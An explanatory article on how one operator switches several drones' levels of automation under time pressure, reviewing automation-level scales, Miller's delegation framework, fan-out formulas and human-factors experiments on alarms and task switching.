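# Switching levels of automation under time pressure when one operator supervises several robots

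## What does it mean to change a robot's level of automation?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while machines carry out the moment-to-moment control, as with drones, undersea vehicles and nuclear plants. A machine's level of automation is how much of a task it handles, and how much authority it has to decide about that task, at a given moment. A switch is a change in one robot's level, up or down, while the robot is working. For example, an operator may take back a decision that a robot had been making, or hand over a decision that the operator had kept. Switches matter most when one person supervises several robots, because the robots must then do much of the work alone, and the operator has little time to spare when one of them runs into trouble.

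Thomas Sheridan split the supervisor's job into five roles, which *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists in order. The operator plans before the automation starts, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes to correct it, and learns from the result. Good planning and instruction reduce the need for intervention. *Research Needs for Human Factors* (National Research Council, 1983) described jobs of this type as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", though this description holds only until something goes wrong.

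Suppose one operator supervises four drones in a search for a missing walker. Each drone flies its own sector without help. Then low cloud blocks the gorge that drone 3 was about to enter. Drone 3 can go around by a short route over a windy ridge or a longer one through the sector that drone 4 is searching. It can hover for a while, but hovering drains the battery it needs for either route, so it must commit to one soon. Before take-off, the operator may have left such choices to the drone or kept them. The operator may also want to change that arrangement now, while the other three drones keep flying.

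### Scales of levels

The best-known scale of automation levels has ten steps and goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. In the version that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ only in when it reports to the operator afterwards: as necessary at level 7, on request at level 8, at the computer's discretion at level 9, and never at level 10.

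The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to an operator who is short of time, because a drone that gets no answer stays where it is at level 5 but moves at level 6.

A single number describes a drone's automation only crudely, though. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each function can have its own level. Drone 3 might point its own camera and work out for itself that the gorge is closed, but only suggest a way round, then fly the chosen course without help. Its level is low for deciding and high for the other three functions. A switch may change only the level for deciding.

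### Delegation and its three dimensions

Chris Miller, a researcher at the firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, took the subdivision further. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) pointed out that the ten levels describe the relationship between person and machine but include little about what each is doing. The four functions add some of that, in coarse categories. Miller replaced them with a hierarchy of tasks and treated a level of automation as an act of delegation, like a manager's instruction to a subordinate, in which three things can vary.

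The first is abstraction. A subordinate told only to get the boss to Los Angeles on Monday has more to decide than one who is also told which booking site to use and what sort of flight to pick. In Miller's drone example, the task "Overfly target" breaks down into getting airborne, flying to the target, photographing it and so on. Flying to the target breaks down further into legs between waypoints. An operator can hand over the whole task, one of its parts, or a single leg.

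Authority is a separate dimension that determines whether the subordinate may book the trip outright or must bring each choice back for approval. Miller's third dimension, which he calls aggregation, covers resources. A subordinate who can spend $5,000 has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100. Authority applies to resources as well as tasks. For example, an army unit's automation might use the unit's own drone freely but need permission to use the battalion's.

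By Miller's definition, the level of automation rises if the machine gets a more abstract task, more resources, or more authority over either. The operator could make drone 3's task less abstract by giving it waypoints, reduce its authority by requiring approval of its route, or increase its resources by letting it enter drone 4's sector. The operator could also make the task more abstract while reducing the drone's authority, for example by letting it work out a way round but requiring approval of the route. No single scale can then show whether the level went up or down.

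For authority itself, Miller proposed seven categories in place of Sheridan's ten levels:

| Authority | What the machine may do | What the supervisor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan the task and carry it out | Nothing, not even a right to a report |
| Inform | Plan the task and carry it out | A report, with no power to stop anything |
| Override | Plan the task and start on it | A report, and the right to step in and change any part |
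| Approval | Plan the task, and carry it out after a yes | The decision before any action |
| Recommend | Propose courses of action | The final choice, including who carries it out |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's work and offer criticism | All planning and execution |
| None | Nothing | The whole task |

Drone 3's choice of route shows how four of these differ. Under inform authority, the drone picks the ridge and flies it, and the operator reads about it afterwards. Under override, it displays "ridge" and, perhaps after an agreed delay, proceeds unless the operator intervenes. Miller warns that the operator may not intervene in time, and that a late intervention may make matters worse. Under approval, the drone works out a route, sends it to the operator and hovers until the operator answers. Under recommend, it proposes the ridge and the valley, and the operator chooses one and then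 either lets the drone fly it or takes the controls.

With plenty of time, override and approval could easily lead to the same flight. But when the operator is busy with drone 1, a drone under override flies over the ridge without anyone's consent, while one under approval hovers and loses battery. Miller's definition of approval includes no fallback for an unanswered request.

The automation's authority can differ between parts of a task. In Miller's example, the automation needs approval to take off, has full authority to fly to the target, and can only recommend how to photograph it. Some settings are fixed regardless of the operator's preference. A policy may require human approval before any weapons release, so the automation can never have more than approval authority for that step. In other systems, no person could check each flight-control command in time, so the automation must have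 full or inform authority over those commands. These fixed settings are a simple case of authorizations and obligations, the rules on what each party may and must do.

### Who makes the switch

Switching is operator-set if only the operator can change the level of automation, system-set if only the system can, and shared if both can. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) lists the usual triggers for system-set switching: a set period of time, a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, a signal from the operator's body, or a prediction from a model of the operator. For example, the US Air Force has a system-set design in its fighters that takes over the flight controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

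With operator-set switching, drone 3's operator would see the closed gorge and move the drone from approval to override before turning to something else. With system-set switching, software would detect that the operator is overloaded and make the same change. Operators who make the change themselves know it is coming and can prepare, but they have to find time to make it. The National Academies committee noted that operators can become too busy to change levels themselves, and a busy moment is often when a change would help.

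The literature uses these terms inconsistently. The committee calls automation "adaptive" when the system sets the level and "adaptable" when the operator does, but Miller used "adaptive automation" in the title of a paper about an operator who decides what to delegate. "Mixed initiative" usually means that the operator and the system can both switch the level, but it also appears on work in which the operator delegates and the software fills in the plan. "Adjustable autonomy" can mean any arrangement in which the level changes during operation, or only those in which the operator changes it. Of two experiments on "adaptive automation", one may therefore have tested switching by the system and the other switching by the operator, and the only reliable way to tell is to check who or what changed the level in each.

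### One robot at a time, or a play

So far the operator has dealt with only drone 3. An operator can also attend to several robots one at a time, but then fan-out (the number of robots one person can keep working at once) depends on how long the operator spends on each. The operator can instead direct the robots as a group.

When Miller, Funk and colleagues wrote *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002), each military drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers, much of whose work was low-level control, often by joystick. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the research through a programme that aimed to let one person control five or more drones. The researchers modelled their interface, the Playbook, on the captain of a sports team, who calls plays instead of steering each player. A play is a named plan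 with a goal and an acceptable set of behaviours for everyone, and it works because the captain and the players already share its definition. In the Playbook, that shared definition is a task model, a hierarchy of tasks and permissible ways of doing them that both the operator and the planning software use.

An operator can call a play and say no more, or go into detail. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguished five kinds of instruction that a supervisor can combine:

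- a goal to reach by any available means
- a plan to follow
- states or actions to avoid
- states or actions that the plan must include
- a policy, meaning a statement of which outcomes are worth more than others

In the prototype, an operator who wanted to disable an enemy airfield picked the play "Airfield Denial" and then had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software could fill in the rest or report that no workable plan existed, for instance because the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range. In extreme cases, these five selections were enough to produce a viable plan for several aircraft. An operator who distrusted the result could go down the hierarchy and set the formation, altitude or waypoints.

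That figure of five may not apply during a mission, because the prototype was a ground station for planning beforehand. Miller was still working on real-time use, where the software must also track what each aircraft has already done, since an airborne drone does not need to take off again. Dealing with a blocked drone while its battery drains is harder than planning before a mission.

Suppose the four search drones are running a play that divides the area among them. The operator can adjust drone 3's leg and leave the play alone, or call a different play that assigns the far side of the gorge to drone 4 and gives drone 3 another task. Calling a different play takes one command, but it also changes the work of drones that had no problem, and the operator has to keep track of all of them afterwards. Experiments have found lower workload with plays, but the National Academies committee warned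 that an operator who commands robots this way may be slower to notice when one needs help.

### The dispute over levels

Many researchers think it is a mistake to talk about levels of automation at all. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, supervisory control, adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative all rest on the idea of levels, so the criticism applies to all four.

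*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes the fullest case against a single ordered scale. It splits "autonomy" into self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can manage on its own, and self-directedness, which is what people allow it to do on its own. The early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do, because a failure would have cost so much. A machine can also be allowed to do more alone than it can manage. A single scale doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it is often unclear which of two arrangements is "higher".

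Their deeper objection is to what they and others call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's activity and leave everything else as it was. If the operator lets drone 3 choose its own route, the operator no longer has to choose but must now follow where the drone goes, judge whether it chose well, and keep drone 4 out of its way. The operator and drone 3 now depend on each other differently, but a level specifies only who makes the decision, so it leaves out this change.

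The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had reached a similar conclusion in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, and Bradshaw and colleagues rely on it heavily. The board's criticism was narrower than theirs. It objected to military services using Sheridan's levels as development roadmaps, as if a vehicle had one level and engineers should climb from each step to the next. It did not object to using the levels to describe the state of interaction at a given time in a mission. It also held that a mission consists of changing functions, each of which is allocated separately to human or computer at any moment. This view is quite close to the four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and it still allows for switching levels.

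David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had devised a scale of automation levels in 1999, defended the use of such scales. The National Academies committee summarizes their defense in four points. First, scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by showing how people and machines can share a function. Second, they provide a systematic way to study how automation affects workload, performance and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next). Third, levels can change over time. Fourth, designers have to divide the work between people and machines anyway.

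The third reply answers the charge that levels are static. The second is harder to defend. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at 18 studies pooled in a well-known meta-analysis and found only four with participants other than students. In those four, and in their own simulator study with licensed nuclear operators, most of the reported correlations between level and outcome were zero. The two nonzero correlations for routine performance had opposite signs. Together, these five studies leave many gaps, so they are weak evidence that levels have no effect, but they make it hard to trust predictions from student experiments about an expert supervising four drones under a deadline.

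Jamieson and Skraaning also cite airlines that first defined rigid levels of automation for the cockpit and then dropped them. Pilots select the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle independently, and the combinations did not form a hierarchy.

None of the four replies really answers the point about interdependence. Kaber has since partly addressed it in a set of slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019). He recommended using a level scale for the first concept of a system, then Johnson's method for detailed design, which analyses how people and machines depend on each other. He also recorded Neelam Naikar's objection that a level describes who does what, whereas a designer needs to know who can do what. This matters directly for switching, because drone 3's route can pass between the operator and the automation only if both are able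 to choose it.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) argues that level scales offer limited guidance on how people and machines form decisions and adapt them over time. The researchers started from a NASA scale that combines eight levels with a four-step decision cycle (observe, orient, decide, act). They added a name and a picture for each level and a note of how closely the human is involved, then built two interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In one, the system proposed tasks and the human selected among them. In the other, the human set goals and the system acted, and the human could intervene afterwards. Two naval experts worked through a scenario that became more urgent in three stages, and they did not clearly prefer either interface. The team then built a mixed version, and two more experts favoured different levels for different steps of the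 cycle. Only four experts took part, and the researchers say they have not yet fully evaluated the mixed version.

They list mode confusion, in which operators misunderstand who is in control, among its disadvantages, and their own proposal could cause it. In the mode they label "human-approved", the system acts after an explicit yes (approval, in Miller's terms) or when a visible veto clock runs out (override). An operator who trusted the label could leave drone 3 waiting while dealing with drone 1, then find drone 3 halfway over the ridge because the clock had run out.

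## Why is one fixed level not enough?

An operator could set all four search drones to the same level of automation before take-off and leave them there. This works while each drone needs about as much help as the operator planned for. When one of them needs more, the operator has little spare time to give it, as a simple calculation shows.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A robot's neglect time is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention. Its interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich used these two times to estimate fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

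Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the clearest derivation. Suppose the operator has just finished with one robot. Until its neglect time runs out, the operator is free to help others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding back the robot that the operator has just left gives:

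fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each search drone works acceptably for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or five. Four drones take up 60 of the operator's 75 seconds in each cycle, which leaves 15 seconds to spare.

Neglect time and interaction time both depend on the level of automation. A drone flown by joystick has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to one. More automation usually lengthens neglect time, but it can lengthen interaction time too. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It could work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take so long that the operator would gain nothing. They also point out that a designer can increase neglect time just by making a robot slower, since it then takes longer to reach the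 next obstacle.

The formula makes several assumptions. It treats the robots as identical and independent, so no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. It uses averages, as if requests for help came at even intervals. It also depends on someone deciding what counts as acceptable work, and a stricter standard shortens the neglect time. Finally, it assumes the operator returns to each robot exactly when its performance reaches the lower limit and leaves exactly when it has recovered. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, call this last assumption a severe limitation, because real operators get distracted or stay a little longer than needed.

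Even if every assumption holds, five drones is the most the operator can handle, and that load leaves no free time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With four drones, the operator in the example is busy 80% of the time. By that standard, three drones would be a sensible load and four would be too many, even if nothing went wrong.

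Whetten and colleagues argue for leaving operators some spare capacity instead of aiming for the highest possible fan-out. In their simulated bomb search, people working in pairs each ran 2.19 robots on average, and people working alone ran 3.47. The pairs found 3.56 bombs per person and the lone operators found 5. The researchers did not count this as a loss because the difference was not statistically significant, but only eight people worked alone in that condition, and a drop of more than a quarter could easily be real. The argument for spare capacity is stronger when a robot may suddenly need a person, because operators already running as many robots as they can must neglect one to help another.

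### Waiting, and moving between robots

The basic formula leaves out the time that a robot spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish two such waits. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs anything. They add both to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

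If each drone in the example waits five seconds on average, fan-out drops from five to four. If it waits 15 seconds, fan-out drops to three.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four armed drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and an average of 264 seconds when the operator was doing nothing else but had not noticed that they needed help. Including both kinds of wait lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. Most of the time was therefore lost while the operator was free to help.

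Moving attention from one robot to another also takes time. Researchers often call this a switching cost, although no robot's level changes. Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. When the operator turns to drone 3, the camera shows what is ahead, but the operator must remember or look up what lies behind the drone and to each side. Meanwhile, the drone's performance may keep falling. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this reorientation separately from the rest of the interaction, because their software recorded mouse movements and could not detect when an operator had understood the problem.

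In a test reported in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people guided two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze. They had eight minutes to bring out as many objects as they could, and they lost any robot still inside at the end. Teams of four to six robots did best overall. Larger teams collected slightly more objects but lost more robots.

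The basic formula's fan-out estimate rose almost linearly with team size. Interaction time hardly changed, but neglect time rose steeply. People with only two robots kept interfering with them and rarely left one alone for as long as it could manage. People with larger teams also sent robots on longer trips. Adding waiting time made the estimates steadier but too low, and none of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings compared consistently predicted the best team size. They also estimated that, as teams grew, people less often chose the robot that most needed help.

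Fan-out is therefore a rough guide for a particular team, job and set of conditions. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) later adapted it into a dynamic model of workload, which suits a mission whose demands change from minute to minute better than a single average does.

### When one drone needs more help

Drone 3 now reaches the blocked gorge, and the operator takes manual control of it, which takes 40 seconds of each round instead of 15. The other three drones still need 15 seconds each, so a full round takes 85 seconds instead of 60.

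Crandall and colleagues' test for mixed teams like this one requires each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Between two visits to drone 1, the operator spends 15 seconds on drone 2, 40 on drone 3 and 15 on drone 4, or 70 seconds in all. Drone 1 can work alone for only 60 seconds, so it spends about 10 seconds of every round below the acceptable standard, as do drones 2 and 4.

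The operator can recover those 10 seconds by raising another drone's level. If drone 4 starts planning its own search lanes and needs only a five-second check, the round shrinks to 75 seconds and the other drones no longer have to wait. Alternatively, the operator could give drones 1, 2 and 4 enough extra authority to work alone for 70 seconds. Unless at least one other level goes up, lowering drone 3's level means accepting worse searching or taking a drone out of the search. Even if another level does go up, the operator has no time to spare, and making that extra change takes attention too.

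Difficult terrain can have the same effect on a whole team. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood gave each of eight people 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving on average. With robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, people kept 5.11 moving when obstacles filled 35% of the maze, and 9.09 in a second competition with 22% obstacles. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, the average rose only from 1.46 to 1.84 in the easier maze. An operator who took nine of the planning robots from the easier maze into the harder one would have nearly twice as many as one person could keep busy, even though the robots and their level of automation were the same.

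### Why not leave the automation high?

Low automation takes up much of the operator's time. Keeping every drone at a high level would, mathematically, increase neglect time and leave the operator more to spare, but a robot that works well alone in one situation may do badly in another. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, offer the rule of thumb that the higher the level of autonomy, the narrower the range of tasks the robot can handle. They recommend matching the level to how long the operator will leave the robot alone.

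Two studies by Crandall and colleagues support this. In the first, 40 students guided robots through simulated mazes by joystick, by telling them where to turn at the next junction, or by laying out a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds without attention, the robots with waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity, while the others were at or near zero. In the second, eight students drove a real robot through a condemned building using turn-by-turn instructions or waypoints. The robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints. Performance was better with turn-by-turn instructions than with waypoints while the operator was attending, but it fell much faster once the operator looked away, so the better level depended on how much attention the operator could give.

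A high level of automation also makes problems easier to miss. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (2007), Goodrich, McLain and colleagues tested this with 16 people, who each guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving two-digit sums at the side of the screen. In some runs they drove the robot themselves, and in others they set waypoints for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, people took significantly longer to notice and deal with a stopped robot when it had been following waypoints than when they had been driving it. When an alarm sounded and an icon flashed, the difference disappeared.

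The delays were short, averaging under three seconds, and each person had only one robot. Still, the result shows that freeing an operator to do other work also lets failures go unnoticed. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't require lowering the level of automation, at least for failures that software can detect.

Some failures are harder to detect. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is quickly getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end. No measure of current progress would trigger an alarm, but the robot will have to come all the way back. In their experiments, people often saw such problems on the map and stepped in before the robot had detected anything. An operator who had permanently handed over the choice of route could not turn the robot around, even after seeing the dead end.

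### What operators do when the levels don't change

In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 23 people each managed three simulated robots (Crandall and colleagues had earlier reported 24 people). The robots had to reach goals scattered around a maze, and a new goal appeared whenever a robot reached one. Some robots needed close direction, while others could be given a general area as a destination and would find their own way there. People worked with every mixture of the two types but could not change a robot's type during a run.

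The researchers had already measured how each type performed with and without attention, and they used those measurements to predict how long each team would take. The predictions assumed that people would attend to the robots in turn and guide each one to its goal. The predictions were close for the simpler mazes, but in the most complex maze, teams with two or three closely directed robots finished much faster than predicted.

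People had stopped attending to the robots in turn. They spread the robots around the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and guided only that robot, ignoring the rest. The researchers compared this to a zone defence in sport. It worked because any robot could collect any goal, which violated the formula's assumption that the robots were independent.

Under a fixed level, operators can adapt only by changing how they divide their attention. A search operator who copied the zone defence would leave drone 4 idle and its sector unsearched. Goodrich and colleagues concluded that a system should let operators change both the level of automation of each robot and how they manage the whole team. For example, an operator who has been directing four drones one by one could call a play for three of them while helping the fourth.

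### Four aircraft at four fixed levels

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, compared several fixed levels directly. Their later paper on waiting times reports the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The 12 participants included students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel, and most had some piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves and already had routes and targets. The operator had to adjust the plan when something unexpected happened and make sure the drones fired at the right targets at the right times.

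Only the support for scheduling and weapons differed between the four groups:

| Condition | Level on the ten-step scale | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule in a table, with the next expected action |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule |
| Super-active | 6 | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

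Three people worked at each level, and nobody switched levels. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected events and a harder one with 13. The events included new threats, new targets and system failures. In the harder session, they came in groups of two or three within 60 seconds. The simulation ran about four times faster than a real mission.

With seven events, scores did not differ significantly between the levels. With 13, scores fell overall, and the active group, which had the most advice, did significantly worse than the other three, including the group with only a table. Those three did not differ from each other.

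Operators in the active group could ask to postpone a target's deadline, and they kept doing so to clear busy periods that the software predicted. Each suggested postponement fixed one clash but could create another later. Predictions for the next five minutes were fairly reliable and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less so, but operators under stress treated them all as equally likely. They spent so much effort on future problems that they neglected current ones.

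The experiment shows that a level which causes no trouble in a quiet period can do badly in a busy one, but not that level 4 is bad in general. Only three people were tested at each level, and a different display might have reversed the result. Cummings and Mitchell also contrast their result with an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues, in which automation that acted only with the operator's consent did better than either manual control or automation that acted unless the operator vetoed it.

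The command sometimes cancelled a target and announced this only in a chat window. Across all groups, operators destroyed one cancelled target in the easier sessions and seven in the harder ones. The super-active group, which worked in the veto condition, also hit more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups. This group had the best understanding of current events, probably because it had less to do, but Cummings and Mitchell suspect that its members trusted the software and stopped checking. Too much trust is at best part of the explanation, because the manual group also made more of these errors and the differences between levels were not statistically significant.

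The paper compares two of the operators who became overloaded in the harder session. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. The other tried to supervise all four at once and left a drone circling for nearly five minutes without noticing. That operator missed six targets, sent a drone through a threat area, and eventually sent two drones home. Narrowing attention worked better here, but these are only two people, and the drones that the first operator ignored still had work to do. Temporarily raising those drones' level of automation might have let some of that work continue, though the experiment did not test this.

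### Events that call for a switch

A robot failure can create the need to switch levels. Cummings and Mitchell separate sudden failures, such as the loss of an engine or a sensor, from slow ones, such as a navigation system that gradually drifts. A sudden failure ends the neglect time at once and can trigger an alarm. With a slow failure, drone 3 might keep flying its lanes while its position estimate gets worse. The operator then needs to take over choosing the route, or at least check more often, before the drone searches the wrong hillside.

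A change in the environment can have the same effect on a drone that is working perfectly. Low cloud or a narrow valley shortens the time the drone can safely go without help, as the denser maze did for Olsen and Wood's robots. Once drone 3 is back over open moorland, the operator should promptly raise its level again, because close control there takes attention away from the other drones for little benefit.

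Demand peaks when several robots need help at once. An operator can comfortably attend to four drones for 15 seconds each in an average round, but if all four need help at the same moment, the last one waits 45 seconds. During a peak, it is often useful to give more authority to a drone that has no problem, because this frees the operator's time for the one that does. The active group's results showed that predicting the peak is not enough by itself. The operator also needs a quick way to reduce the load, and the prediction must not add to the operator's work.

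Finally, the operator may have information that the robot lacks. Suppose a ranger radios that the missing walker's jacket has turned up beside the ridge path, while the drones are working normally and the weather is unchanged. Drone 3's software ranks the valley above the ridge because of the wind, but the operator now has a good reason to send the drone over the ridge and must take back the decision about where it flies. A system that switched levels only when a drone failed, the weather changed or the operator was busy could leave that decision with the drone.

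## What does a switch cost an operator who is short of time?

Changing a drone's level of automation may take a single click, but the work before and after it takes much longer. Suppose drone 3 has full authority over its route when it reaches the blocked gorge. It hovers for 60 seconds in case the cloud lifts, and will then take the valley because its software ranks that route first. The operator has heard about the jacket beside the ridge path and wants to choose the route instead, but is busy with drone 1 for the first 15 seconds of the hover.

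### The steps of a downward switch

The times in this table are illustrative, and the last column is mostly inference, because experiments have timed only a few of the steps.

| Step | What the operator does | Seconds | Likely effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the need | Finishes with drone 1, then sees that drone 3 has stopped | 15 | Comes later |
| Find the robot | Selects drone 3 and opens its camera view | 3 | Little change |
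| Rebuild situation awareness | Works out drone 3's position, heading and battery, and where drone 4 is | 15 | Shorter |
| Choose a level | Decides whether to approve a route, pick one from a list or fly by hand | 5 | Dropped in favour of a familiar level |
| Issue the command | Changes the setting | 2 | Little change |
| Confirm it | Checks that drone 3 is now waiting for instructions | 3 | Dropped |
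| Act | Compares the routes and sends drone 3 over the ridge | 15 | Shorter |
| Hand back | Restores drone 3's authority once it is past the gorge | 5 | Postponed or forgotten |
| Return to the others | Checks drones 1, 2 and 4 | 45 | Shorter |

Drone 3 sets off after 58 seconds, two seconds before the deadline. A better button for changing the level could save at most two seconds, while understanding the situation and choosing a route together take 30 seconds. If the operator notices the problem five seconds later, the drone leaves for the valley before it receives the new route.

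Switching one drone also leaves the others unattended for longer. In the earlier calculation, each drone could work acceptably for 60 seconds without attention. If the operator visited drone 2, then drone 4, then drone 1, for 15 seconds each, drone 2 has been alone for 73 seconds by the time drone 3 moves. It has spent 13 seconds below the acceptable standard, and the operator still has to hand drone 3 back.

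The operator may be tempted to skip confirming the command because the switch usually works. If the switch fails, though, the operator spends 15 seconds choosing a route for a drone that is about to follow its own plan. The operator can also easily forget to hand control back, because the emergency is over by then. Drone 3 would then need close attention for the rest of the search, so the operator could supervise fewer drones.

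### Alarms

An alarm can shorten the first two steps. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* with simulated ground robots that searched an office building for victims. The robots followed waypoints by themselves until they failed. The operator then had to find the failed robot, drive it by hand to its next waypoint, and let the automation resume, so each repair included a switch down and a switch back up.

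In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, one had a panel that showed every failure, and one showed a single failure at a time, in order of arrival. The total delay between robots failing and the operator selecting them was 933 seconds with the full panel, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 with none. Only the difference between the full panel and no alarms was statistically significant.

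The full panel may have made people slower to mark victims. After selecting a robot that had a victim in view, they took 17.6 seconds on average to mark the victim on the map, compared with 14.9 seconds without alarms. The researchers treat this time as a sign of situation awareness, because the operator must work out where the robot is and which way its camera points. People without alarms had to keep watching the map to find failures, which may have helped them orient themselves later. The evidence is weak, since a test across all three displays found no significant difference. None of the displays changed the number of victims found or the overall workload ratings.

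The second experiment used eight robots and failures that took different amounts of time to repair. Thirty people worked with the full panel, with single alarms in order of arrival, and with single alarms that put the quickest repair first. In queueing theory, quickest-first gets the most jobs done. But with the full panel, where they chose for themselves, people resolved 17.8 failures per session, compared with 17 under quickest-first and 15.7 in order of arrival. They also overlooked more victims with the full panel, 15 on average compared with 13 and 11 in the other two conditions, and reported more frustration.

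Lewis and colleagues suggest that people lose efficiency when software chooses the next robot for them. A single alarm identifies one robot but gives little information about the rest of the team, so the operator has to rebuild situation awareness at every switch. In a later analysis of multi-robot data, *Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance for control of multiple robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) argued that good guidance can fail because people have difficulty following it in the form they receive it.

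Neither ordering rule accounted for how long a robot could wait. If drone 3's route problem took the longest to solve, a quickest-first display would put it last, and the operator might not see the alarm until the drone had left for the valley.

An alarm can also carry more of the information that the operator needs. Nylin, Lundberg and Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, point out that someone who takes over must understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it. This may take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start. They propose that, when the automation reaches the limit of what it can handle or decide alone, it consult the person in four steps:

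1. The automation identifies a need for help.
2. It works out whether, when and how to present the problem.
3. The person takes in the information and responds.
4. The automation carries out the answer.

In one air-traffic example, two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them right, but that would bring it too near the next controller's sector, and the software has no authority to arrange an exception. It therefore presents the problem to its own controller, who can call the neighbouring controller or choose a longer left turn. The controller has to respond while a turn would still keep the aircraft far enough apart.

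A message about drone 3 could show both routes, how each would affect the battery, drone 4's position and the time left. The operator could then choose the ridge without first opening the camera view or picking a level of automation. Nylin and colleagues developed this idea with a scripted scenario, so it is a design proposal, not evidence that people answer faster.

### Changing tasks at a high level of automation

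Operators may also be slower to switch tasks when the robots are more automated. In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010), Peter Squire and Raja Parasuraman had people supervise four or eight partly autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. People acted more slowly when they switched tasks than when they repeated one. Switching took longer at the high level of automation than at the low level, but the number of robots did not affect the delay from switching.

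The experiment measured changes between tasks, not changes in a robot's level of automation, so it applies to only part of the sequence in the table. It suggests that an operator who has been supervising highly automated drones may be slow to start a different task, such as choosing drone 3's route, possibly because a high-level command covers more behaviour and the operator has more to reconsider before giving a new one. Participants chose when to change tasks. If they tended to do so when the game became difficult, the difficulty may have caused some of the delay.

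An operator supervising eight robots may have twice as many reasons to change tasks as one supervising four, so the total time spent changing tasks can grow even if each change takes no longer.

In an earlier experiment, Squire, Greg Trafton and Parasuraman (2006) compared interfaces for controlling several simulated vehicles. People lost less time changing strategy with a flexible interface, which let them choose how much to delegate, than with one that offered only fixed automated behaviours. The flexibility seems to have helped more than it hurt in that experiment, although having more options could have slowed people down by adding a decision.

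### Raising a level

An upward switch takes fewer steps. To free time for drone 3, the operator might let drone 4 plan its own search lanes. This takes one command, and the operator doesn't need to work out which way drone 4's camera is pointing or choose its next turn.

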